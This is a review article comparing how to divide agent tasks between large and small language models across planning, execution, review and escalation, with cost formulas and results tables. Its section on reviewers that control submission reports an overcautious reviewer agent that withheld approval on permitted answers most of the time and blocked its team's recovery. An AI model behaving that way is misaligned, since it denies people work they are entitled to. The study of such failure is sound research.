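When a small model shares a task with a large one, the developer has to decide which steps justify the large model's higher running cost. Some researchers use the large model for planning, since a wrong plan wastes all the work that follows. Others use it for execution, where an agent encounters web pages, files and error messages that the plan didn't cover. A third option is to use one strong model throughout. Experiments from 2026 support each of these choices.

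### A large planner with a small executor

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, compared the roles on questions that mostly require combining several facts. The planner splits each question into sub-questions about single facts. For each sub-question, a fresh copy of the executor searches a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia for at most three turns and returns a short answer with evidence. The executor never sees the original question. Another model then writes the final answer from the sub-questions and the executors' reports.

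That last model was always Qwen3 32B, so a better planner or executor could not raise the score by writing better answers. Cai and colleagues chose it partly because it already knew few of the answers. Without search, it answered 18.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 36.7 percent for a DeepSeek model.

They used 3,869 questions from five benchmarks and scored the answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches the reference. In one series of tests, they varied the planner and kept the smallest executor. In the other, they varied the executor and kept the largest planner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). They also tried each model in both roles.

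| Model | As planner, with a 1.7-billion executor | As executor, with a 284-billion planner | In both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 27.9 | 39.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 28.0 | 40.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 29.6 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 32.3 | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 33.9 | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, trained as executor | – | 41.8 | – |

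Enlarging the planner added 11.3 points, while enlarging the executor added only 2.6. Cai and colleagues conclude that splitting up the question is the bottleneck and that developers should devote their parameters to that step.

The two series have different starting points, however, and nobody tested a small planner with a large executor. As a partial check, the last column shows that raising the planner from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters adds 4.4 points, and then raising the executor to 14 billion adds 4.3, so the two roles matter about equally up to that size. The planner's advantage appears mainly with the largest planners. Nearly half of the planner's 11.3-point gain comes from replacing Qwen3 32B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which changes the model family and the training as well as the size.

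The result for the trained executor is more clear-cut. Cai and colleagues first examined the errors of the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model, which searched a second time in only 11 of 6,348 cases, compared with 40 percent for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They then fine-tuned the small model on about 2,200 successful searches, some its own and some from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They included examples with two searches only if DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed when limited to one.

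The trained model matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an executor and used 37 percent fewer tokens. It also matched it under GLM-5.1, a planner it had not trained with, scoring 42.5 percent to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 42.1. Its training taught it when to search again, a procedural skill of the kind that distillation passes on well.

General training in search was less useful. An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to answer whole questions by searching reached 41.5 percent as an executor. But when another model judged the answers by meaning, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter one. Cai and colleagues suspect that it tried to re-plan sub-questions that needed only a lookup.

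Dai and Mohammadi (2026), in *Who Plans, Who Edits?*, tested the same division on repairing analog chip layouts. The planner reads reports from checking software and decides what to change, and the executor turns each intended change into edits from a fixed list. The software checks the layout again after every edit, so a bad repair cannot count as a good one. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have not disclosed the models' sizes, so the study compares stronger and weaker models by price tier.

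The researchers ran two pairs of models with the roles both ways round:

| Pair | Stronger model plans | Weaker model plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 of 17 repaired | 3 of 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 17 | 6 of 11 |
| Total | 26 of 34 | 9 of 22 |

Strong planners did better overall, but almost all of the difference comes from the OpenAI pair. The Anthropic pair's success rates were 59 and 55 percent. Three of Luna's eight failures as a planner also had little to do with the quality of its ideas, because the program could not read its badly formatted plans.

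The study gives firmer evidence that a plan helps a weak model. Working alone, Luna and Haiku each repaired 1 layout in 11 attempts. Luna could evidently make the edits once it had Astra's plan for what to change.

### A large executor with a small planner

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *AgentCollab*. They used a Huawei research agent with a planner that writes a high-level plan and an executor that searches the web and reads the pages it finds. The small model had 7 billion parameters and the large one 38 billion. They tested the agent on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of 289 Chinese-language questions whose answers are hard to find online.

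| Planner | Executor | Correct answers (%) | Speed compared with the large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 18.3 | 1.54 times |
| 38 billion | 7 billion | 24.6 | 1.39 times |
| 7 billion | 38 billion | 27.3 | 1.24 times |
| 38 billion | 38 billion | 34.6 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the executor's advantage to its direct contact with the web. The executor determines the quality of the evidence, and its mistakes affect every later step.

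The advantage is only 2.7 points, or 8 questions out of 289. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the order of the two middle rows could easily be due to chance. The benefit of using the large model in both roles is much clearer. The large planner added 6.3 points and the large executor 9.0, while using the large model for both added 16.3, about the sum of the two, so a developer who used the small model in either role to save money would have lost a large part of the benefit.

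Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to show that an agent can do better by switching models partway through a task, a form of escalation, than by fixing the models' roles in advance.

### One strong model throughout

Dividing the work has a drawback, because the planner has to put into words everything the executor needs to know. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested whether the division is worthwhile. They gave agents 729 office tasks, such as creating records and ordering equipment, on three business platforms. They compared a single agent that wrote and ran its own commands with a pair in which one copy of the same model planned and another executed.

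With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single agent completed 72.7 percent of the tasks and the pair 74.8 percent, but the pair cost 43 percent more. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent completed 78.7 percent and the pair 78.8 percent, and the pair cost 16 percent more. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so even the 2.1-point difference with Sonnet is weak evidence that the pair does better.

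The same model always did both the planning and the execution, so this experiment can't show which role needs the larger model. It tests whether a separate plan helps a model that could have planned for itself. Bechard and colleagues found that a separate plan helped Sonnet most on ERPNext, the least common of the three platforms, where Sonnet's score rose from 67.6 to 74.4 percent. Of the 24 ERPNext tasks completed only with a separate planner, the researchers had labelled 13 hard because they chained several dependent steps. Planning could lower scores on simpler tasks, as when Opus's score on GitLab fell from 80.2 to 76.1 percent.

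Small models working alone did much worse than a strong one on these tasks. With the single-agent design, Qwen3.6 27B completed 54.5 percent of the tasks and Gemma-4 31B 46.1 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Dai and Mohammadi found a case where dividing the work did harm. One of their circuits, an amplifier, had two faults, and repairing one could make the other worse. Resistance in its ground network reduced its bandwidth, and two wires that ran too close together made it less stable. Working alone, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 repaired the amplifier in all 9 attempts. When the same models planned for a cheap executor, they succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts.

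In further attempts, the same three models carried out their own plans one step at a time and succeeded in only 1 of 7, so the weak executors were not the only problem. Dai and Mohammadi conclude that splitting the repair into separate intentions was itself the obstacle, since a model that sees all the evidence can fix both faults with one joint change. Astra's plans were an exception and worked in all 4 attempts, even with Luna as the executor.

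The questions in Cai and colleagues' test, by contrast, relied on separate facts, such as the father of an earl and the mother of that father. Looking up one does not change the other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.2 percent when it did everything itself and 39.2 percent when it only planned and the 1.7-billion-parameter model searched. Dividing the work also kept long search results out of the planner's input.

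### Why the studies disagree

These experiments differ in their tasks, models and definitions of the roles, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of task through the same system. For each, they took a small and a large model from the same family and tried all four ways of assigning them to the two roles.

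They then divided the total gain between the roles with a method from game theory, the Shapley value. It averages the benefit of upgrading a role first and the benefit of upgrading it second:

planner's share = ½ × (large planner only − both small) + ½ × (both large − large executor only).

The executor's share uses the same formula with the two roles swapped, and the two shares add up to the total gain. The last row of the table applies the formula to Gao and colleagues' results. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

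| Task and models (billions of parameters) | Both small | Large planner only | Large executor only | Both large | Planner's share | Executor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records, Qwen3.5 (4 and 27) | 60.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | +29.0 | +3.0 |
| Software repair, Qwen3.5 (4 and 27) | 28.2 | 40.3 | 19.8 | 47.6 | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| Software repair, gpt-oss (20 and 120) | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 25.8 | +12.8 | +5.0 |
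| Varied software tools, gpt-oss (20 and 120) | 18.7 | 24.6 | 38.8 | 29.8 | −1.5 | +12.6 |
| Mathematics with Python, gpt-oss (20 and 120) | 50.0 | 43.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | −3.1 | +28.1 |
| Financial documents, Qwen3.5 (4 and 27) | 28.7 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 57.3 | −5.7 | +34.3 |
| Chinese web research (7 and 38) | 18.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 34.6 | +6.8 | +9.5 |

The bottleneck therefore changes with the task, even within the same system and model family. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how much the executor still has to decide once the plan is ready. For most of the clinical questions, the main decision is which call to make to a records database, so a good plan leaves the executor little to decide. In the financial task, the executor has to find figures in long documents, and the planner cannot predict what the executor will find.

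The same explanation fits the conflict between Cai et al. and Gao et al. Cai's executor received one narrow question and had three turns to answer it from Wikipedia. Gao's agents worked on the open web and typically took about 20 steps per question, so the executor had to decide which pages to trust and where to look next. Both papers call this role execution, but Gao's executor did work that Cai's planner would have done.

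The studies also cover different ranges of model size, and a role may require a certain level of capability but gain little from more. In the mathematics task, replacing the 20-billion-parameter executor with the 120-billion one added 25 points or more. Yet in the same task, Qwen3.5 27B carried out Claude Opus 4.6's plans as well as Opus did (80.6 percent versus 80.2 percent). Cai's trained model reached the required level with 1.7 billion parameters because its job was so narrow.

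Whether planning or execution needs the large model more can depend as much on the choice of models as on the task. On software repair, Jiang and colleagues found that the planner's size mattered more in both families. But in their full results, the executor mattered more when they paired the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model with GLM-5.1, whose successor GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. With the small model planning and GLM-5.1 executing, the pair solved 72 percent of the tasks, slightly more than GLM-5.1 solved in both roles. With the roles swapped, the pair solved 36 percent. By the same formula, the executor accounts for 48 points of the gain and the planner for 12.

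Some strong models also write plans that do not suit the model executing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 planned for GLM-5.1, the pair solved only 32 percent of the software tasks, although each model solved more than 65 percent when it both planned and executed. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) identifies the handover from planner to executor as an important source of failure. An executor that works in a generic loop may not follow the plan's structure, and giving it an explicit plan improved results only modestly.

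Jiang and colleagues' results for single combinations of models deserve some caution. One of their tables gives 28.4 percent for GLM-5.1 planning for Qwen3.5 27B with varied software tools, and another gives 67.0 percent. Their broad finding doesn't depend on that combination, since the large differences for clinical and financial tasks come from other models.

### What a cheaper executor saves

Execution usually costs more than planning. Jiang and colleagues calculated that the executor cost a median of about six times as much per task as the planner, with ratios ranging from 2.1 for clinical records to 13.8 for mathematics. A planner writes one short plan, but an executor rereads its growing record of tool results at every turn. In one run on financial documents, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task and the executor read 239,071.

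Suppose a task costs $7 when a large model does both the planning ($1) and the execution ($6). If a small model at a tenth of the price per token does the execution with the same number of tokens, execution costs $0.60 and the whole task $1.60, a saving of 77 percent. If the small model needs three times as many tokens, execution costs $1.80 and the task $2.80, which still saves 60 percent. Using the small model only for planning would reduce the total to $6.10, a saving of 13 percent.

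In general,

saving = r / (1 + r) × (1 − p × t),

where r is the executor's cost divided by the planner's, p is the small model's price as a fraction of the large one's, and t is the number of tokens it uses for each token the large model would have used. At a tenth of the price, the saving disappears only when the small executor uses ten times as many tokens.

| Executor's cost compared with the planner's | Same number of tokens | Three times the tokens |
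|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (clinical records) | 61% | 47% |
| 6 times (about the median) | 77% | 60% |
| 13.8 times (mathematics) | 84% | 65% |

The cost ratios come from many pairs of models with different prices, so they are only a rough guide to any particular pair. But the mathematics result fits the calculation well. Using Claude Opus 4.6 for both planning and execution cost $1.28 per task, while using Opus to plan and Qwen3.5 27B to execute cost $0.11, or 92 percent less, with no loss of accuracy.

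This arithmetic explains why a developer would like the answer to be "large planner, small executor", but it assumes that the cheap team succeeds as often. Dai and Mohammadi therefore divided the total spending, including failed attempts, by the number of successful repairs:

| Cost per successful repair | Converter | Amplifier | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | $1.19 | $0.27 | $0.19 |
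| Astra plans, GPT-5.6 Luna edits | $0.58 | $0.43 | $0.58 |
| GPT-6 Sol alone | $0.28 | $0.11 | $0.11 |

Luna costs a fiftieth as much as Astra per input token, yet the pair was cheaper than Astra alone on only one of the three circuits, partly because the system consulted the planner again whenever an edit failed or made things worse. On the converter, Astra used 39 percent as many tokens when planning as when working alone, so even a free executor would have saved only about 61 percent.

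Sol, a mid-priced model, was cheaper than both on every circuit and never failed. A developer who compares a divided team only with the most expensive model may therefore miss the simpler option of using one mid-priced model that is good enough for the whole job.

### Do planners need size for knowledge or for reasoning?

The advantage of large planners may fade if it comes from better reasoning, since small models have improved quickly at reasoning. If it comes from knowledge, it should last, because small models are limited in how much they can store. Cai and colleagues write that planning demands "broad world knowledge" as well as long-range reasoning, but they did not test the two separately.

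The published example of a failure is one of reasoning. The task was to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as planner, the first query was for his father and the second was for his father's mother, and the team reached the right answer, Margaret Montgomerie. With Qwen3 1.7B as planner, the first query was for Hugh's mother. The executor correctly returned Anne Livingstone, the next query was for her parents, and the team's final answer was the wrong grandmother. Choosing the right first query required working out that a paternal grandmother is a father's mother, which takes no knowledge of Scottish earls.

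The separate benchmark scores offer more evidence than one example can. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require connecting several facts, enlarging the planner from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of answers judged correct from 55.6 to 69.7 percent. On PopQA, which asks for single facts, the share hardly changed, going from 39.9 to 38.4 percent. We would expect this difference if the larger Qwen planners helped by dividing up questions better, because PopQA questions need little dividing.

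DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception. With it as the planner, the PopQA score rose to 46.7 percent, although there was still little work to divide. One possible reason is its greater knowledge. A planner that has partial knowledge of the answer can detect when a report is about the wrong person and send another question. Using the same model to write all the answers kept DeepSeek-V4-Flash's knowledge out of the writing but not out of the planning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may also be better at phrasing questions and checking reports, so this result is only weak evidence that knowledge matters.

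Planning also takes judgement about which steps are worth trying. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measures this in AI research by giving models eight open-ended problems. Each model designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. A model that reaches a human expert's score using half as much computing on experiments counts as having twice the expert's "taste". Across 20 models released since 2023, the best models' efficiency on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

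Because the coding agent stayed the same, the gains must come from better choices and better reading of the results. The benchmark compares successive models without isolating the effect of size, so it does not show that judgement needs more parameters. Still, the gains were far faster than those in factual recall at a fixed model size, which Li found to be close to zero. Larger models could account for some of the difference.

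*rTaste* (2026) is weak evidence that size matters. It asked models to propose five inexpensive experiments based on a new paper. About three in five proposals from four larger models met *rTaste*'s standard, compared with about one in five from two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. The smaller models probably also differ from the larger ones in training.

Extra reasoning may also help more with judgement than with rare facts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 48 percent of the pairs at low reasoning effort, which is no better than guessing, and on 60 percent at the highest effort. A human expert would score an estimated 77 percent. The gain is uncertain because the test had only 92 pairs.

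Practical know-how seems to be the knowledge a planner is most likely to need. For example, the ERPNext platform has a setting called "so_required", short for "sales order required". When its value is 1, the platform allows invoices without a sales order, the reverse of what the name suggests. A planner that relies on the name will write a clear, logical plan that produces the wrong result.

The agents in Bechard and colleagues' experiments made up for some of this by exploring. On the harder ERPNext tasks, the planner often looked up how the platform defined its fields before writing a plan. In another experiment, a single agent running Sonnet 4.6 saved notes on what it discovered and reused them in later tasks. Its success rate rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext but only 1.6 on GitLab, whose commands it seemed to know already. On ServiceNow, the third platform, the notes cut the cost per task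 by 44 percent because the agent no longer had to rediscover the same details.

Notes and exploration can therefore replace some stored know-how if the agent can inspect the system and see that something went wrong. They are less likely to help with a software library that silently drops rows from a large file. A planner that doesn't know about the problem will not include a step to count the rows, and an executor that follows the plan has no reason to add one. Jiang and colleagues make the executor's dependence on the plan explicit by instructing the planner to leave it no judgement calls.

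The experiments on dividing work were not designed to isolate the effect of a planner's knowledge. Most gave their models searchable documents, tool lists or error reports, which supply much of the knowledge a small model lacks. A direct test would compare planners that reason equally well but know different amounts. For example, researchers could give a small planner a large model's notes on the relevant software and measure how much this narrows the performance gap between the two models.

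## Who should review the work, and when should a small model hand over?

A reviewer can still catch a mistake that the planner and the executor both missed. With the library that silently drops rows, a reviewer that has learned about this default can flag the missing row count. This is the main argument for giving the review to the large model, because a model can notice a missing step only if it has learned that the step belongs there. A reviewer also writes little, often just a verdict and a few comments, so the large model's high price per output token adds little to the cost.

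Most of the cost of a review comes from reading, because the reviewer has to go through everything the others produced. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to the software developer Adam Bien in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*. If a reviewer reads 100,000 tokens of code and logs and writes 1,000, the review costs $0.42, of which $0.40 is for reading. Using a small model as the reviewer would save most of this, and it may be good enough where a test or a source document settles the question.

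### Checking mathematics

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separately varied which model wrote a solution and which model checked it. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems, then judged samples of every model's solutions without seeing the correct answers.

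Checkers found errors much more easily in solutions written by weak models. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong mathematics solutions, but only 17 percent of Qwen3 32B's. Weak models often contradict themselves or get a simple step wrong. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

Teams that use a small model to write solutions can benefit from having a larger model check them. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma-2 9B trailed Gemma-2 27B by 10.3 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

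A better checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct solution because their own is wrong. Neither Qwen2.5 7B nor GPT-4o helped much on the hardest problems or when the strongest models wrote the solutions, so the two were about equally useful in those cases.

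*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well newer models check steps in solutions to open-ended advanced mathematics problems. When three leading models checked their own solutions, each one's share of correct judgments was higher than its share of correct steps. The paper takes this as a sign that a checker may not need to be as strong as the author. However, this is a low bar, because if 70 percent of a model's steps are right, a checker that approves every step is correct 70 percent of the time.

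### Reviewing code

In code review, omissions are the hardest errors to see. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A patch by GPT-5.4 was supposed to reject any value other than True or False, so it tested whether the value was in (True, False). Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through. When Llama 3.1 8B was given only the changed lines of nine patches with omissions, it accepted all nine.

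The researchers then gave six reviewers organised but unchecked notes on each patch, covering the requirements, the changed code and possible gaps. In another condition, the reviewers also received the results of the project's official tests. The table shows the percentage of the 90 defective patches that each reviewer rejected, followed by the percentage of the 32 correct patches that it rejected by mistake.

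| Reviewer | Parameters | Unchecked notes: defective, correct | Official test results: defective, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70, 75 | 98, 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 32 billion | 69, 66 | 96, 9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 43, 44 | 91, 47 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 51, 41 | 100, 0 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 28, 19 | 90, 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 69, 62 | 100, 0 |

With unchecked notes, none of the reviewers could reliably tell good patches from bad ones. The three smallest rejected defective patches about as often as correct ones. The other three did only 7 to 10 points better, which could be due to chance with so few correct patches. With test results, even the 8-billion-parameter model was almost perfect.

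That second result is less impressive than it looks because the same tests defined which patches counted as correct. It shows that a small model can usually read a decisive test result, which an ordinary program could also do. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend acting on clear test results automatically and sending only unresolved cases to a reviewer.

Such tests rarely exist in advance. In a more realistic version, a language model wrote tests, the system kept only those that failed on the original code, and Llama 3.1 8B judged any patches that remained undecided. This system rejected 76 percent of the defective patches but also 66 percent of the correct ones. Of the patches that failed one of these tests, 82 percent were defective. Passing one was only weak evidence that a patch was correct, because 30 percent of the patches that passed were correct, compared with 26 percent of all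 patches.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared three Anthropic models from the same family. Anthropic has not disclosed their sizes, but Opus is the most capable and expensive, and Haiku is the cheapest. Each model reviewed the same 90 patches to Django, of which 55 were wrong even though they had passed a benchmark's tests. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and the researchers varied how much effort the models spent.

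| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

More effort made up for most of the difference between the models. Haiku at high effort missed only slightly more wrong patches than Opus at medium effort and cost about 8 percent as much. But every reviewer accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 83 percent are correct before review. After review, 91 percent of the accepted patches are correct with Opus at medium effort, and 90 percent with Haiku at high effort.

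The reviewers may not be at fault for some of these misses, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem description may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those patches, the benefit of extra effort is no longer clear.

Stored knowledge did not obviously help either. Opus could reproduce 67 percent of the lines in the official fixes from the problem descriptions alone, not counting lines that the descriptions contained. But when its review relied heavily on memory of the official fix, it accepted 71 percent of wrong patches, compared with 46 percent otherwise. Remembering a fix may make a similar-looking patch seem right, though harder patches could also explain the difference.

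Small reviewers can also reject more correct work, which then gets redone unnecessarily. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Claude Haiku rejected 18.6 percent of correct programs under the study's "Full" prompt, while Claude Opus rejected 3.8 percent. The smaller of two Qwen models also rejected more correct programs than the larger one, 18.4 percent compared with 9.4 percent.

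The best evidence that reviewers need broad knowledge comes from a larger benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark contains 1,000 changes to open-source software that introduced bugs developers later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna gave the best results for its price among the cheaper models.

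Reviewers did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. Some failed because they trusted a misleading description or misunderstood how an outside library behaves. On 800 changes from private company code, where more bugs required knowledge of the project, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. A large model has no stored knowledge of private code, so its size helps less there. The researchers advise developers to supply that knowledge in writing. Prompting reviewers to explore the code more improved performance by up to 5.8 percent and cost 10 percent more.

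### Checking facts

A small model can check claims well when it has the source. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to decide whether a document supports a claim. Writing out its reasoning before the verdict raised its accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model search the web for evidence. It judged 76.4 percent of real-world claims correctly, more than earlier systems built on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. This compares whole systems, so better search and better division of the task into steps probably explain much of the gain.

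Without a source, the checker has to rely on what it has stored. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well a second model's surprise at an answer identifies errors. A 270-million-parameter Gemma model was right only 10 percent of the time. When Llama 3 8B was given one right and one wrong answer from Gemma, its surprise was higher for the wrong one 84 percent of the time. The figure was only 60 percent for answers from Mistral 7B, which was about as accurate as Llama, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 85 percent. A checker that has no more knowledge than the model that wrote the answer may therefore add little.

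### When the reviewer controls submission

A reviewer often decides both whether the work is right and when the team submits it. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested how this affects a team's ability to recover from mistakes. The same model played planner, executor and reviewer, and the team had six rounds to solve each problem. If the reviewer approved an answer, an outside evaluator that knew the solution checked it and gave the team a hint if it was wrong. Without approval, the team started another round with no feedback.

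For comparison, the researchers gave all three agents the same short prompt to continue the work, without assigning roles. The third agent's approval still led to submission. The table shows the results for Gemma-4 31B on 1,600 competition mathematics problems.

| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers later corrected | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| Submissions per problem with a wrong first answer | 1.27 | 3.20 |
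| Final accuracy | 84.6% | 92.1% |

The two teams were equally accurate on their first answers, so the roles did not help there. After that, the team with roles missed most of its chances to learn from the evaluator because its reviewer was so cautious. Even when the reviewer's instructions allowed approval, it withheld approval 75 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the third agent in the team without roles. The team with roles never submitted anything for 84 of the 316 problems it first got wrong.

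The researchers then kept the role prompts but submitted the answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On a sample of 400 problems, the share of corrected answers rose from 19.8 to 61.3 percent. Teams using gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B also recovered more often without roles, and two models did the same on college science problems.

This setting strongly favoured frequent submission because the evaluator was free to use, was always right and gave hints. A strict reviewer makes more sense when each submission costs money or a mistake reaches a customer. Where a reliable test exists, a developer should let the team run it without waiting for the reviewer's approval. The study did not vary model size, but it shows that a large reviewer could make a team perform worse if the team needs its approval before running such a test.

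### Routing, escalation and consultation

One way to decide which model handles a task is routing, where a program reads the request and chooses a model before any work begins. This avoids paying for a failed attempt, but the program has to judge the difficulty from the request alone. For example, a request for code to load a large file looks easy, though the way the library handles the rows can make the task hard.

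Escalation puts the decision after the first attempt:

1. The small model does the task.
2. A test, a second model or a measure of the small model's confidence gives the result a score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the system returns the result.
4. Otherwise, a larger model does the task again, with or without the small model's attempt as a starting point.

The developer sets the threshold using past tasks. Raising it catches more errors but sends more work to the large model. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou at Stanford University used this method in FrugalGPT, where a small trained scorer judged each answer from a chain of commercial models. They reported that FrugalGPT could match GPT-4, the best single model they tested, at up to 98 percent lower cost.

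With consultation, the small model keeps the task and queries the large one when it gets stuck. Dai and Mohammadi's circuit-repair system worked this way, returning to the large planner whenever an edit failed. Consultation saves money because the large model processes only what the small one sends, but that may leave out the detail that would have revealed the problem.

Commercial tools combine these methods. Kaviani explains in *Open weight models are here* that Amazon's coding tool Kiro has an "Auto" mode that mixes frontier and specialised models and tries to detect what the user intends. Kilo, which makes another coding tool, suggests in *we analyzed 10643 ai code reviews* having a stronger model review a cheap model's code, and also having an open model check a frontier model's work.

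*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) describes escalation in medicine. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes on patients' visits, and an automatic checker compared them with the source material. The checker accepted 26.8 percent of the first drafts and 83.2 percent after revisions. When a frontier model took over the failures, the system produced an accepted note for 99.6 percent of visits, compared with 98.4 percent when the frontier model wrote every note. The small model mostly had the facts right but put them in the wrong section. The same checker was used to measure success, so notes with errors it missed counted as accepted.

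### What it costs to try the cheap model first

Amazon's coding test of December 2026 shows how much depends on the checker. Amazon (2026) reports that its new model Ergo passed 65.4 percent of the tasks at an average cost of $1.41, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3 percent. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Ergo is cheap but large, with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026).

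Suppose an attempt by Ergo costs 1 unit, an attempt by Opus costs 10, and their rounded pass rates are 65 and 85 percent. If checking is free and perfect, every task costs 1 unit for Ergo's attempt, and the 35 percent that Ergo fails each cost another 10 for Opus's attempt. The average is 1 + 0.35 × 10 = 4.5 units per task, compared with 10 if Opus did every task.

A real checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts a fraction m of wrong answers and rejects a fraction f of right ones. If Opus solves every task that Ergo solves, then

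cost = 1 + 10 × [0.35 × (1 − m) + 0.65 × f],

success = 0.65 + 0.20 × (1 − m).

The last two rows of the table use error rates from the code-review experiments, although Amazon's tasks may be easier or harder to check.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 4.5 | 85% |
| Misses one wrong answer in five | 20% | 0% | 3.8 | 81% |
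| Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort | 47% | 6% | 3.2 | 76% |
| Generated tests and Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 66% | 8.0 | 80% |

When a checker misses errors, fewer tasks reach the expensive model, which lowers the cost but gives the user more wrong answers. False alarms use up the saving by sending correct work to the expensive model. The price of the check itself matters less. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a review by Opus at medium effort cost about $0.09, or 7 percent of Ergo's cost per task in Amazon's test.

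The assumption that Opus solves everything Ergo does is probably too strict. If the two models' failures were independent, trying both with a perfect checker would succeed on 95 percent of tasks. The true figure probably lies between Opus's own success rate and 95 percent.

The saving also depends on the task and the prices. With perfect checking, trying the cheap model first saves money whenever its success rate exceeds the ratio of its price to the large model's, which is 10 percent here. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, Ergo passed only 21.3 percent of the tasks, so at the same prices the average cost would be 8.9 units instead of 10. When Bien ran both models on a podcast-processing task, Ergo was only three to five times cheaper than Opus. If Opus costs 4 units instead of 10, trying Ergo first on Amazon's coding tasks saves 40 percent instead of 55.

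### Admitting ignorance

Many questions have no test or source to check the answer against. The system then has to rely on the small model to signal when it doesn't know, and models differ greatly in how often they do so. When small Gemma models failed obscure questions in Li's probes, they had guessed 89 to 97 percent of the time. For GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 models, the figure was only 3 to 4 percent. A small model can therefore admit what it doesn't know if its training encourages that.

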